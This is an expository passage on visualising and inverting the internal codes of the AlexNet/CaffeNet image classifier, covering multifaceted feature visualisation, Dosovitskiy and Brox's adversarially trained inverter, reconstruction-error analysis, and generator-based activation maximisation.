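Wei and colleagues separated variants within a class by controlling which neurons in fc6 and fc7 could contribute to the class score. When they switched off a random half, as dropout does during training, different halves gave images with different poses, species, layouts or sizes. The choice of neurons affected the result more than the random starting image did. They showed only two variants for each class.

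Nguyen and colleagues developed a more systematic method, multifaceted feature visualisation, and tested it on CaffeNet. For a class neuron, it has five steps:

1. Compute the fc7 codes of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class.
2. Reduce each code from 4,096 numbers to 50, then arrange the photographs on a flat map so that those with similar codes lie close together.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
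4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
5. Start activation maximisation from each average instead of from noise.

For the "grocery store" neuron, the results included rows of produce in different colours, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. CaffeNet labelled one of the produce images "custard apple" and another "fig", with "grocery store" in second place. These labels are understandable, because many training photographs of grocery stores also show rows of fruit.

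The colours were much more natural than in earlier work, and the images were more coherent. Some of this improvement must come from the starting image, which already contains a typical arrangement of colours. For "milk can", the averaged starting image had a blurry brown area that became a table in the final image.

Several tests suggest that the search did more than sharpen the average. Nguyen and colleagues started it from a blend of two ostrich photographs, one showing heads against a blue sky and the other a distant group on grass. The search usually produced one type of scene or the other, not a mixture, and changed details such as the number of birds. It still produced ostriches when it started from the average of photographs of wild dogs, cows and giraffes that had activated the "ostrich" neuron. The main object in these images therefore came from the network, while the colours and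 setting came more from the starting image.

Other images did not resemble the cluster they started from. When the search started from stuffed or sliced peppers, it produced whole ones. This may be because the neuron does not respond to the stuffing, or because whole peppers, which are more common in the training set, are easier for the search to reach.

### Hidden neurons in fc6 and fc7

Neurons in fc6 and fc7 have no class label, so Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 validation photographs that activated each neuron most. For one fc6 neuron, the search produced an image that looked like a cross between a scuba diver and a turtle. The neuron's top photographs included both, along with sharks, whales, bells, human faces and trucks. Even when the search started from the average of a cluster of faces or cars, it ended with something like a turtle wearing goggles. For another fc6 neuron,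 searches from very different starting images all led to a yellow dog combined with a bathtub.

The fc8 neurons responded to a narrower range of concepts than those in fc6 and fc7. The images for "restaurant" included plates of food and whole rooms by day and by night, but all of them fitted the label. This is expected because fc6 and fc7 neurons can help recognise many classes.

Nguyen and colleagues considered two explanations for the mixed images. Their clusters may have been impure, in which case a better method would separate the divers from the turtles, or the neurons may really respond to a mixture or to something abstract, such as "something underwater". They used the deconvnet and layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the activations back to the pixels of individual photographs, but could not settle the question. The deconvnet images were too noisy to interpret. Layer-wise relevance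 propagation highlighted the outlines of many different shapes, so the neuron might just respond to a round outline resembling goggles.

The second explanation fits the earlier finding by Szegedy and colleagues that single neurons were no more meaningful than random combinations of neurons. If a concept is spread over many neurons, maximising the activation of one neuron will not produce a clear picture of the concept, however good the prior.

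### What the scattered parts mean

Even the better methods often repeated parts of an object. Training photographs for "beacon" usually show one lighthouse, but the synthetic images showed several, or pieces of several. By early 2016, the two main explanations were that the neuron still responds to unusual layouts, or that the prior is too weak to prevent them.

Mahendran and Vedaldi took the scrambled images as a sign that the network is highly invariant to pose and to objects being partly hidden. Nguyen and colleagues had argued similarly in 2014 from their fooling images. They reasoned that if a network had learned the overall structure of objects, extra copies of a part should lower its confidence rather than raise it.

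An experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that the tolerance depends on the class. They maximised a class score using only some of the 36 positions in pool5's grid. For "terrier", a dog's head appeared at whichever positions they used. For "monastery", domes appeared at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom, so the network had learned at least a rough vertical order for that class.

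Yosinski and colleagues proposed the second explanation, writing that earlier priors "may simply have been too weak". Their images of beetles had connected structures more than 100 pixels long, which blur and decay could not have produced. The search also encourages repetition, because each step strengthens the ostrich heads already in the image and starts new ones elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues noted in their 2019 survey that adding another local part is easier than coordinating changes across the whole image.

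In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues tried to prevent repeated object parts with centre-biased regularisation. Their program starts with heavy smoothing, which tends to give a single blurred object. It then reduces the smoothing and the step size in stages, while enlarging the canvas and concentrating the updates near the middle. The images had far fewer repeated parts, and the one for "milk can" showed a single can. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the network had learned the global structure of objects, contrary to what they had inferred from the fooling images.

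That conclusion is only partly justified. The shape of the can must come from the network, but the number of cans may not, because a program that mostly changes the centre of the image tends to draw one object whether or not the neuron responds to the number. Even if a coherent image produces a high activation, a scrambled one might do just as well. A direct test would rearrange the parts of a coherent image and measure the change in activation. Nguyen and colleagues came closest to this in 2014 when they erased repeated features from images, but those images were abstract patterns that already looked unlike photographs.

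The two explanations are compatible. A second ostrich head comes from the gradient, since a smoothness penalty can't create one. The gradient adds the head because doing so raises the neuron's score, which requires some tolerance in the neuron. But many images, both coherent and scrambled, may score highly, and the prior and the starting image influence which of them the search finds.

The fc8 layer as a whole may still preserve the layout even if a single class neuron tolerates changes in it. When an ostrich moves across the picture, the "ostrich" score could stay the same while many of the other 999 scores change slightly. Dosovitskiy and Brox's inverter used all 1,000 scores, which may be why it could recover the approximate positions of objects even though the images made for single neurons were scrambled.

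## Dosovitskiy and Brox add feature and adversarial losses, February 2016

An inverter trained on pixel error approximates the expected pre-image, so its images are blurred. An inverter trained on feature error tends to produce fine-grained noise, because for every photograph there are many unnatural images with nearly the same AlexNet code. In February 2016, Dosovitskiy and Brox combined the two errors with a third term that penalises images that don't look like photographs, and called the result a deep perceptual similarity metric, or DeePSiM.

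### The loss and its networks

The inverter, which Dosovitskiy and Brox now called the generator G, turns the code φᵢ = Φ(xᵢ) of a training photograph xᵢ into an image G(φᵢ). Two more networks evaluate that image during training. The comparator C computes features for comparing the image with the original photograph, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that the image is a real photograph.

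| Network | Input | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator G | code from one AlexNet layer | image | trained |
| Comparator C | photograph or reconstruction | features, usually AlexNet's pool5 | fixed |
| Discriminator D | photograph or reconstruction, without the code | probability that the image is a photograph | trained alongside G |

Training adjusts the generator to minimise a weighted sum:

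L = λ_img L_img + λ_feat L_feat + λ_adv L_adv

L_img = Σ ‖G(φᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

L_feat = Σ ‖C(G(φᵢ)) − C(xᵢ)‖²

L_adv = −Σ log D(G(φᵢ))

L_img is the squared pixel error from 2015, and L_feat is the same distance measured between comparator features. AlexNet computes fc6, fc7 and fc8 from pool5, so an image that exactly matched a photograph's pool5 features would also match the photograph's code in all three layers.

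L_adv is the adversarial loss. It is about 4.6 if the discriminator gives a reconstruction a 1% probability of being a photograph, and 0.7 at 50%. The discriminator trains at the same time, to minimise

L_discr = −Σ [log D(xᵢ) + log(1 − D(G(φᵢ)))],

which is low when it gives photographs a high probability and reconstructions a low one. As the generator improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced this kind of training in 2014 as generative adversarial networks (GANs). It is prone to instability, so Dosovitskiy and Brox paused the discriminator's training whenever L_discr fell below a tenth of L_adv. They kept the pixel term mainly to steady the training.

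The weights were 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the pixel term, 0.01 for the feature term and 100 for the adversarial term. They mostly compensate for the different sizes of the sums. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and each of an image's 154,587 values is wrong by 30, L_img is about 139 million before weighting and 278 after. If the discriminator assigns a reconstruction a 1% probability of being a photograph, the adversarial term adds 460.

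Only the generator receives the code, so the discriminator can't penalise a realistic image for showing the wrong thing. Only the pixel and feature terms tie the output to a particular photograph. According to the layer sizes in the supplementary material to the 2016 paper, the discriminator's convolutional layers cover overlapping patches of 63 × 63 pixels at 11 × 11 positions, and the next step averages the results over all positions. This suits its purpose of checking local statistics such as sharpness and texture, but makes it poor at checking larger structure, such as whether a dog's legs are attached to its body.

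The generator for fc6 resembles the 2015 inverter but has six up-convolutions instead of five, with extra convolutional layers between them. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained each generator on 500,000 to a million batches of 64 photographs.

### Why feature error blurs less

Feature error also favours an average, but of comparator features instead of pixels, which loses less detail. When black and white stripes shift by one stripe width, a feature that detects stripes anywhere within a small area hardly changes, so the average feature still indicates stripes, whereas averaging the pixels would give grey. Dosovitskiy and Brox chose convolutional features because these tolerate small, smooth deformations but are sensitive to edges and textures.

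An anonymous conference reviewer of Dosovitskiy and Brox's paper questioned whether distances between such features mean anything. In a network with ReLUs, doubling one neuron's output and halving the weights that the next layer applies to it leaves the network's final output unchanged, but makes that neuron count four times as much in the squared distance. The objection is correct, and the scale is partly an accident of training. In practice the scale seems to matter little, since comparators with quite different weights also gave usable reconstructions.

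### Removing one term at a time

To test whether the loss needs all three terms, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained fc6 generators without some of them.

| Terms used | Reconstructions from fc6 |
|---|---|
| pixel | over-smoothed |
| pixel + adversarial | sharp, but not the objects in the photograph |
| pixel + feature | very noisy |
| feature + adversarial | close to the full loss, with artefacts at the border and sometimes elsewhere |
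| all three | best |

Without the feature term, the generator produces sharp images of the wrong objects. The pixel term alone would produce a blur, such as a brown patch on a green background. The discriminator gives blurred images a low probability, so the generator has to replace the patch with something sharp. A dog, a cow and a tree stump may all fit the patch about equally well, and the discriminator accepts any of them because it doesn't receive the code. The feature term also requires the replacement to have pool5 features similar to the original's, which rules out a tree stump if the original showed a dog.

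Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. When the data do not determine the image, a method can reduce its average error past a certain point only by making its images easier to distinguish from real ones. This holds for any measure of error, including distances between deep features, although the conflict tends to be milder for measures that capture what an image shows. They also trained networks to clean up noisy pictures of handwritten digits, using pixel error plus an adversarial term. As they increased the weight of the adversarial term, the results changed gradually from "blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate".

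For squared error, the price of perfect realism is at most a factor of two. Suppose a method picks a photograph x′ at random from all those with the same code as the original x, according to how likely each is. With m as their average,

E‖x − x′‖² = E‖x − m‖² + E‖x′ − m‖² = 2E‖x − m‖²,

because x and x′ vary independently around m. The squared error is twice that of the blurred average, and the distance is about 1.4 times as large. At fc6, a generator trained on pixel error alone had an image error of 46%, and the full loss raised this to 55%. If 46% is close to the minimum, a perfect random choice would have an error of about 65%. The generator with the full loss therefore lies somewhere between the average and a random choice. In exchange, its feature error fell from 79% to 48%.

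The supplementary materials for *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2017) report a similar experiment, again with generators for fc6. Comparing features at pool5 gave better images than comparing them at fc6 or at both layers, probably because fc6 features are too abstract to constrain an image's details. In both experiments, the feature loss produced natural images only when combined with the adversarial loss. Without it, the 2017 images were blurry, whereas Dosovitskiy and Brox had described theirs as noisy. The two experiments used somewhat different combinations of losses, which may explain the difference.

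### Reconstructions from pool5 to fc8

The full loss gave almost perfect reconstructions from pool5, with natural colours and sharp details. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers kept the main features and colours of the photograph and the positions of large objects. Some photographs of simple objects and landscapes were recovered nearly intact even from the 1,000 scores of fc8.

The generators also made clear errors. For one photograph, those for fc7 and fc8 produced a dog that was not in the original. More than 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so a generator trained on these photographs is likely to produce a dog when the code is ambiguous. An inverter that produces blurred images would probably have turned the same code into a brown smudge. Viewers would have known not to trust the smudge, but they could mistake the sharp dog for part of the original photograph.

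Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted mixtures of two fc6 codes, as they had in 2015. One object again warped smoothly into the other, but this time the images were sharp. Adversarial training had used only the codes of real photographs, so the generator had not been directly trained to produce natural images from mixtures. The smoothness is less informative than the sharpness, because a small change in a generator's input changes its output only slightly.

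Another worry was that the generator had memorised the training photographs and was retrieving the closest one. One reviewer asked for a comparison with the nearest training images, and the supplementary material contains one. For several validation photographs, Dosovitskiy and Brox found the nearest training photographs by pixel distance and by the codes of each AlexNet layer. One photograph had a near-duplicate in the training set. For the others, neighbours chosen by deep codes showed similar subjects, but the reconstructions usually matched the photograph's particular features better, especially for varied classes such as dogs. The generator therefore does more than retrieve whole photographs, though it could still be reusing pieces of them.

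### Encoding and decoding repeatedly

If a reconstruction preserves what AlexNet detected in the photograph, AlexNet should compute a similar code from it, and inverting that code should give a similar image again. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested this by feeding each reconstruction back into AlexNet, inverting the new code, and repeating. The images began to change significantly only after four to eight rounds. The supplementary material continues to 20 rounds and includes an fc6 inverter trained on pixel error, whose images quickly drifted from the original. AlexNet computes quite different codes from these blurred images than from the photographs, and each round adds to the difference.

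The test rules out errors in which the generator draws details that AlexNet encodes as something else, because the picture would soon change. But an invented detail can survive every round. A generator might draw the same golden retriever, in the same pose, for every code that suggests the breed. AlexNet's code for that picture would suggest the breed again, so the image would never change after the first round, even though everything except the breed was made up. Stability therefore has to be judged together with how closely the first reconstruction resembles the original photograph.

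Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, analysed the same problem for methods that reconstruct images from incomplete measurements, such as fast MRI scans. Even if a method's images are realistic and consistent, meaning that measuring the reconstruction would give the original measurements to within the noise, it can still add false details if they barely change the measurements. The maximum size of these details depends on how far apart two realistic images with the same measurements can be.

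For AlexNet, the code takes the place of the measurement. Suppose half the photographs with a certain code show a dog with a collar and half show it without one. A generator that always draws the collar would pass any test based on re-encoding and be wrong half the time. Iagaru and colleagues also prove that a consistent method will add small false details if its reconstructions for a given measurement are too similar to one another, and a generator that returns one image per code has no variation. Their guarantees don't apply directly, because the fc6 generator isn't consistent in their sense. Its feature error is 48%, so a reconstruction's code is about half as far from the original's as an unrelated photograph's code is.

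### Other comparators

AlexNet served both as the network to invert and as the comparator, and its training on labelled photographs could have influenced the reconstructions twice. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore tried three alternatives to the pool5 comparator when inverting fc6:

- AlexNet's fc6 features.
- The pool5 features of VideoNet, a network with CaffeNet's design that Wang and Gupta had trained on videos without labels. Its training brought the features of frames from the same clip close together and pushed those from different videos apart.
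- The pool5 features of an AlexNet with random weights, which had learned nothing.

AlexNet's trained pool5 features gave the best reconstructions, but the other comparators also preserved the main characteristics of the images. VideoNet had a slightly lower image error than AlexNet, 51% against 55%, though its feature error was higher. A comparator can therefore be useful without being trained on labels. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) later supported this with a large set of human judgements of similarity. Deep features from networks trained with or without labels matched these judgements better than traditional measures did.

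The result with random weights is harder to interpret. An untrained network still has AlexNet's local filters and max-pooling, so its features could plausibly register edges and textures while tolerating small shifts. But one reviewer of Dosovitskiy and Brox's paper pointed out that there was only one example, and that it looked rather like the result of training with no feature term, so the random features may have contributed very little.

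### Detail that the code does not contain

A strong learned prior can add plausible details that are missing from the code. This concern also applies to activation maximisation, for which Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) adopted the fc6 generator in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) wrote of this method in *Feature Visualization* that learned priors give the most photorealistic images, but that it may be unclear what came from the network and what from the prior. In 2016, a reviewer had made a similar point about inversion. The adversarial term seemed to make the generator use image data from the training set, and its convolutional design also restricted the images it could produce.

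The realism of a reconstruction is almost no guide to its accuracy. In *Making Sense of CNNs*, Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) measured the realism of images that this type of inverter produced from photographs of animals. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real ones, so lower is better. The scores were 25.2 for conv5, 24.9 for fc6 and 27.2 for fc7, and worsened noticeably only at fc8, to 36.1. Realism therefore changed little up to fc7, although image error in the 2016 experiments had already risen from 43% at pool5 to 61% at fc7.

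The objection is weaker for some details than for others. The 2015 inverter, trained without an adversarial loss, produced blurred images but still recovered the colours and rough positions of large objects, including the colour of a blue apple. The discriminator can't have supplied the layout of a scene either, because it averages over positions. Dosovitskiy and Brox also used the same loss to train a variational autoencoder, which can generate new images from random codes. Its images had realistic textures but lacked global structure, so the loss alone doesn't ensure a coherent scene. Strands of fur, leaves and facial features are much more doubtful, because the new loss added them and they increased the distance to the original's pixels. Part of that increase may come from correct textures in slightly wrong places.

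Dosovitskiy and Brox hoped to apply their method to recordings from real brains. Researchers who later reconstructed pictures from brain activity ran into this problem. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) explains why people are easily misled. A realistic reconstruction was good evidence that a method had captured what the person saw when realistic images were hard to produce, but modern image generators produce them whether or not the method has captured it. *BrainBits* (2024) found that such methods use relatively little of the brain recordings and that many of the details come from the generator's prior. It recommends reporting how well the generator scores without brain signal.

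A similar control for AlexNet would be to invert the code of a different photograph of the same class and see how closely the result resembles the original. Any resemblance must come from the class and the prior, not from the original photograph's code. The control also needs a fixed procedure for choosing images because, as *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) notes, researchers have obtained convincing reconstructions even from randomised brain data by generating many and keeping the best.

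Another approach is to invert the same code with priors of different strengths. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) does this for features predicted from electrical brain recordings, using plain pixel optimisation, an untrained generator whose only prior is its architecture, and a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. A detail that appears only with the diffusion model probably comes from what that model learned about photographs.

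The most direct test of what a code determines would be to generate many realistic images from it and see which details stay the same. If a dog's collar appears in some images and not in others, the code doesn't determine it. Dosovitskiy and Brox could not get such varied images by adding random noise to the generator's input, even if the discriminator also received the code. One reviewer was sceptical of the whole approach for this reason, arguing that diverse samples would give a much better understanding of what a code leaves open. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* repeated the criticism in 2018. The blur in the 2015 inverter's images had at least roughly indicated how much information a layer had lost, which a single sharp image does not.

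## How reconstruction error changes from conv5 to fc8

In their 2016 paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox compared three ways of inverting AlexNet's last layers: Mahendran and Vedaldi's search, their own 2015 inverter trained on pixel error, and the new generator trained on the combined loss. The table gives the errors as percentages. They use CONV5 to mean the pooled output, pool5.

| Method | Error | pool5 | fc6 | fc7 | fc8 |
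|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with hand-made penalties | image | 71 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| | feature | 19 | 19 | 16 | 9 |
| Inverter trained on pixel error | image | 35 | 51 | 56 | 58 |
| | feature | – | – | – | – |
| Generator trained on combined loss | image | 43 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| | feature | 37 | 48 | 45 | 29 |

Dosovitskiy and Brox reported no feature errors for their 2015 inverter. The closest substitute is the larger fc6 inverter they trained on pixel error in 2016, which had an image error of 46% and a feature error of 79%.

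The image error rises from layer to layer with every method, but the search's feature error halves between pool5 and fc8. After rounding, the search's four feature errors match those Mahendran and Vedaldi published for their strongest smoothness penalty. Their weakest penalty gave a lower error at all four layers, so the search can match the features more closely than the table shows.

The inverter's error increases most at fc6. Dosovitskiy and Brox wrote in 2015 that the error there was "roughly twice as large as from CONV5". The later figures don't support this description, since they are 35% for conv5 and 51% for fc6, a ratio of only 1.46. Squaring the errors would give a ratio of about 2.1, but the 2015 paper defines the error as a distance, not a squared distance.

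### What the percentages mean

Using the average of all photographs as every reconstruction would give an error of about 71% (1/√2), so an inverter's pixel error must be below 71%, not just below 100%, to show that it has learned anything from the code.

The 71% figure is exact for squared distances but only approximate here, because Dosovitskiy and Brox average unsquared distances. If half the photographs had three times as much contrast as the other half, they would lie three times as far from the average image, which would then score about 67%.

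This baseline makes it possible to estimate how much of the variation in pixel values an inverter recovers. Let e be the image error as a fraction, and D the average distance between two photographs. The inverter's squared error is about e²D², and the average image's is about D²/2. The share of the pixel variance that the inverter recovers is therefore about

1 − e²D² / (D²/2) = 1 − 2e².

For the 2015 inverter, the formula gives these estimates:

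| Layer | Image error | Pixel variance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| pool5 | 35% | about 75% |
| fc6 | 51% | 48% |
| fc7 | 56% | 37% |
| fc8 | 58% | 33% |

If the average image scored 67%, the estimate for pool5 would hardly change, at 73%, but the one for fc8 would fall to 25%.

The estimates also depend on the inverter. The larger 2016 inverter raised the fc6 estimate from 48% to 58%, although AlexNet's code was the same. Better inverters might raise the other estimates too.

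An inverter that recovers a third of the pixel variance may recover less than a third of what the picture shows, because most of the variance in a typical photograph comes from large areas, such as a bright sky above dark ground. The inverter can reproduce these areas and still miss an animal's eyes, which cover few pixels.

By the same measure, the search does no better than the average image at pool5 and does worse in the deeper layers, although its images contain recognisable parts of objects.

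### Left and right inverses

Feature error and image error move in opposite directions because they measure two kinds of inverse that Dosovitskiy and Brox distinguished. Feature error measures how well a method works as a right inverse R, for which Φ(R(φ)) = φ, and image error measures how well it works as a left inverse L, for which L(Φ(x)) = x. The search approximates a right inverse, and the inverter trained on pixel error approximates a left inverse.

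An exact right inverse exists for all codes that images produce, since it can return any image with the given code. An exact left inverse exists only if no two images share a code, because it would receive the same input for both and could return only one of them.

The set of pre-images can only stay the same or grow with depth. The search therefore has at least as many correct answers at fc8 as at fc7, which can make a right inverse easier to find. The inverter also has at least as many possible originals to choose between, which can make a left inverse harder to find.

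This argument holds for exact matches, but it doesn't guarantee that the measured feature error will fall at every step, because each layer has its own code and normaliser. The generator's feature error rises from 37% at pool5 to 48% at fc6, then falls to 29% at fc8. The error probably rises at fc6 because the combined loss compares images by their pool5 features, so training reduces the distance reported in the table directly at pool5 but only indirectly at fc6.

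### An example with two pixels

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, a and b, and a layer encodes it as the single number |a − b|. Suppose also that exactly two natural photographs, (0, 1) and (1, 0), have the code 1, and that they are equally common. The table shows what different methods might return when the original is (0, 1).

| Method | Image | Code of the image | Squared distance from original |
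|---|---|---|---|
| Average of natural photographs | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Search with a perfect natural image prior | (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 or 2 |
| Search without a prior | for example (5, 6) | 1 | 50 |

An inverter trained on squared error learns to return (0.5, 0.5), a grey picture. Its squared error is always 0.5, while choosing one of the two photographs at random gives an average of 1. But the grey picture has no contrast, so its code is 0 instead of 1. The search finds a picture with the right code, though it may be the mirror image of the original. Without a prior, the search may also return pixel values that no photograph contains.

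A smoothness penalty moves the search away from an exact match. If it minimises

(|a − b| − 1)² + 0.25(a − b)²,

the best difference between the pixels is 0.8, so the code is wrong by 20%.

The average has the wrong code because the absolute value is not linear. If the code were a + b, both photographs would again have the code 1, and so would their average. AlexNet's ReLUs and max-pooling are also non-linear, so the same can happen there.

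### When grey beats stripes

A lower image error doesn't necessarily mean a better picture. In Dosovitskiy and Brox's example of black and white stripes, a plain grey image has half the error of an otherwise perfect copy shifted by one stripe width. Grey can still have the lower error when the shift is much smaller.

In an image of alternating black (0) and white (1) stripes, each 8 pixels wide, shifting the pattern by 2 pixels makes a quarter of the pixels wrong by 1, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. A plain grey image is wrong by 0.5 at every pixel, which also gives 0.25. If the shift is 3 pixels, grey has the lower error, although the shifted stripes look more like the original. Neighbouring positions in pool5's grid are 32 pixels apart, so reconstructions could plausibly misplace fine textures by this much.

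Dosovitskiy and Brox found a similar conflict with small autoencoders that compressed 64 × 64 pixel images into 512 numbers. Training on squared pixel error gave an image error of 15.3%. Training on the combined loss gave 21.5% with AlexNet features as the comparator and 19.8% with features from Exemplar-CNN, a network that had learned to tell image patches apart without class labels.

They then trained simple classifiers to name the object from the 512 numbers. The classifiers were right 34.6% of the time for the autoencoder trained on pixel error, 52.3% for the one trained with AlexNet features, and 50.1% for the one trained with Exemplar-CNN. The autoencoders with higher pixel errors had preserved more of the information that identifies an object, or at least made it easier for a simple classifier to use. Class labels can't be the main reason for the improvement, since Exemplar-CNN was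 trained without them and helped almost as much.

The generator's higher image error at fc6 (55%, against 51% for the 2015 inverter) is therefore not good evidence that it recovers less of the picture. Image error is more useful for comparing layers with the same method, because the bias towards grey then affects all the figures.

### Why the largest step is at fc6

Between pool5 and fc6, the 6 × 6 grid disappears and the number of values falls from 9,216 to 4,096. The code is also one layer closer to the class scores, and AlexNet was trained only to classify images correctly. Any of these changes could contribute to the rise in error.

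Some information is necessarily lost between pool5 and fc6 because fc6 is smaller. Before rectification, each of the 4,096 fc6 values is a weighted sum of the 9,216 pool5 values plus a constant, so the pool5 code can change in at least 5,120 independent directions without affecting fc6. The effect on pictures depends on how much the codes of real photographs vary in those directions.

In the later layers, the number of values in a layer doesn't predict the inverter's image error well. The error rises by 5 percentage points from fc6 to fc7, which have the same number of values, but by only 2 points from fc7 to fc8, where the number falls by three quarters.

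The best evidence about the effect of training comes from Dosovitskiy and Brox's autoencoders, whose fc6 codes had the same size and layout as AlexNet's but could be decoded into much better images. AlexNet's training objective is therefore the best-supported explanation for most of the lost detail.

Networks with random weights offer another comparison, because training hasn't adapted them to any task. In *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained inverters to minimise pixel error for AlexNet and the deeper VGG16, using both trained and random weights for each network. At AlexNet's conv3, the error was almost the same with either set of weights. In VGG16, the error increased sharply with depth when the weights were trained but only slowly when they were random.

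He et al. suggest that classification training discards irrelevant information and encodes the rest in a form that is harder to turn back into an image. Their inverters also learned faster on features from networks with random weights than on features from trained ones, which fits the second part of this explanation. But they tested only convolutional layers, so their results don't cover the step to fc6.

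An earlier paper, *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016), describes inverting a 19-layer VGG network with random weights. A picture of a monkey could be reconstructed well from every convolutional and pooling layer, but reconstructions from the first two fully connected layers showed only its rough contours. This is weak evidence about AlexNet because the experiment used average pooling instead of max-pooling, and the monkey picture was also the reference image for assembling the random network.

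Still, the result suggests that detail can be lost without classification training removing it. A fully connected layer with random weights may already lose much of the detail, while training for reconstruction can produce weights that keep more. AlexNet was trained to classify images, which didn't directly favour such weights in fc6.

The effect of losing the grid is harder to assess. The fc6 code can preserve an object's position without a grid, but its inverter has to learn how to lay out the picture, while the pool5 code is already arranged spatially. This could make the fc6 code harder to decode even where it contains the necessary information. The larger fc6 inverter closed 5 points of the 16-percentage-point gap between the 2015 errors for pool5 and fc6. The true gap may not be 11 points, however, because a larger pool5 inverter might also have reduced the error.

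Max-pooling discards exact positions before fc6. Zhang, Lee and Lee (*Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification*, 2016) studied this loss by giving their AlexNet inverters both the code and the pooling switches, which record where each maximum came from, as in Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet. The reconstructions were almost perfect from every layer, including fc8, with only slight changes in local contrast and colour saturation.

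The switches, which record the positions lost in max-pooling, contain a great deal of information about the photograph. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that AlexNet preserves nearly all the information in an image except these positions is therefore too strong. AlexNet's 122,464 switches can hold up to about 388,000 bits, or 48 kilobytes, which is more than a JPEG of a picture this size usually needs. The inverter might reconstruct most of the picture from the switches and use little from fc8. One could check this by combining one photograph's switches with the fc8 code of another. If the first photograph still came back almost unchanged, the detail must have come from the switches.

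### Decodable information and used information

A successful inverter shows that a layer contains certain information, but not that AlexNet uses it to classify the image. Probes, small models that researchers train to read a property such as an object's colour from a network's code, have the same limitation. An inverter is in effect a probe that reads a whole picture. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for analysing neural networks, warns that a code can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later steps never access.

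*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example. A network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three hidden values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. Its output is a copy of the second hidden value. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first hidden value, but changing that value from 5 to 100 would still leave the output at 9.

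To find out whether a network uses some information, one has to change that information and see whether the output changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a vision transformer they had trained to count black shapes on a grid. This kind of network has a separate list of numbers for each patch of the image, and another list used to compute the final answer. In a technique called activation patching, they copied the numbers for one patch from the network's calculation for one image into its calculation for another.

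In the last layers, probes could read the count from a shape's patch with over 90% accuracy, but copying that patch's numbers had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes were much less accurate, yet copying the numbers for a single shape could change the answer from 1 to 2, even though both images had a shape there. Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images. They used one network and very simple pictures, but this is enough to show that high probe accuracy and an effect on the answer can each occur without the other.

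AlexNet could have unused information too. It computes the 1,000 scores of fc8 from the 4,096 values of fc7, so the fc7 code can change in at least 3,096 independent directions without changing any score. An inverter for fc7 could use differences in these directions to draw a background that has no effect on the classification. Conversely, a small detail such as the shape of a beak could distinguish two species of bird but be lost in a blurry reconstruction.

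There is some evidence that CaffeNet uses colour information in fc6 and fc7, at least for apples. Its label changed when Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured the apple, and each layer receives its input only from the layer before, so the colour must have affected the label through fc6 and fc7. However, CaffeNet does not necessarily use all the colour information that the inverter uses.

An equivalent test for position would move an object within the picture. It would have to check the label separately from the full list of fc8 scores, because the label depends only on which score is highest. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that their reconstructions depended mostly on the 995 scores outside the top five. Changing these scores can alter the reconstruction without altering the label, as long as they stay below the highest score.

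## Activation maximisation through the fc6 inverter, from May 2016

In May 2016, Nguyen and colleagues, including Dosovitskiy and Brox, used the fc6 inverter as a learned natural image prior for activation maximisation. Earlier searches adjusted the pixels directly and needed penalties or blurring to keep the image natural. The new method, deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM), instead adjusts the 4,096 numbers of a code, which the inverter turns into an image.

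### The search over codes

The method uses two networks and keeps the weights of both fixed. The generator G is the fc6 inverter that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained with their combined loss, and it turns a code φ into an image G(φ). The target network contains the neuron j under study. It can be CaffeNet or another network. The search looks for the code that maximises

Φⱼ(G(φ)) − λ‖φ‖,

with λ = 0.005. This is the neuron's activation for the generated image, minus a small L2 penalty on the code. For a code of length 100, the penalty is only 0.5.

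The program also keeps each code value between 0 and 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of that fc6 neuron's activation over a set of validation photographs. The lower limit is 0 because rectified values can't be negative. This clipping improved the images substantially. But it treats each value separately, so it can't exclude combinations that no photograph would produce.

To adjust the code for the "candle" neuron, backpropagation starts at the candle score in fc8 and works back through the target network to the pixels, as in any pixel search. It then continues through the generator to the code:

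∂Φⱼ/∂φₖ = Σᵢ (∂Φⱼ/∂xᵢ)(∂xᵢ/∂φₖ).

Here xᵢ is one of the image's colour values and φₖ is one of the 4,096 code values. The program changes the code slightly in the direction of this gradient, the generator redraws the image, and the process repeats.

The sum over pixels helps suppress noise. Suppose raising one code value brightens 100 neighbouring pixels equally, and the activation's derivative is +0.01 for half of these pixels and −0.01 for the other half, in a checkerboard pattern. A pixel search would brighten one half and darken the other, adding speckle. In the code search, the contributions cancel and the code value does not change.

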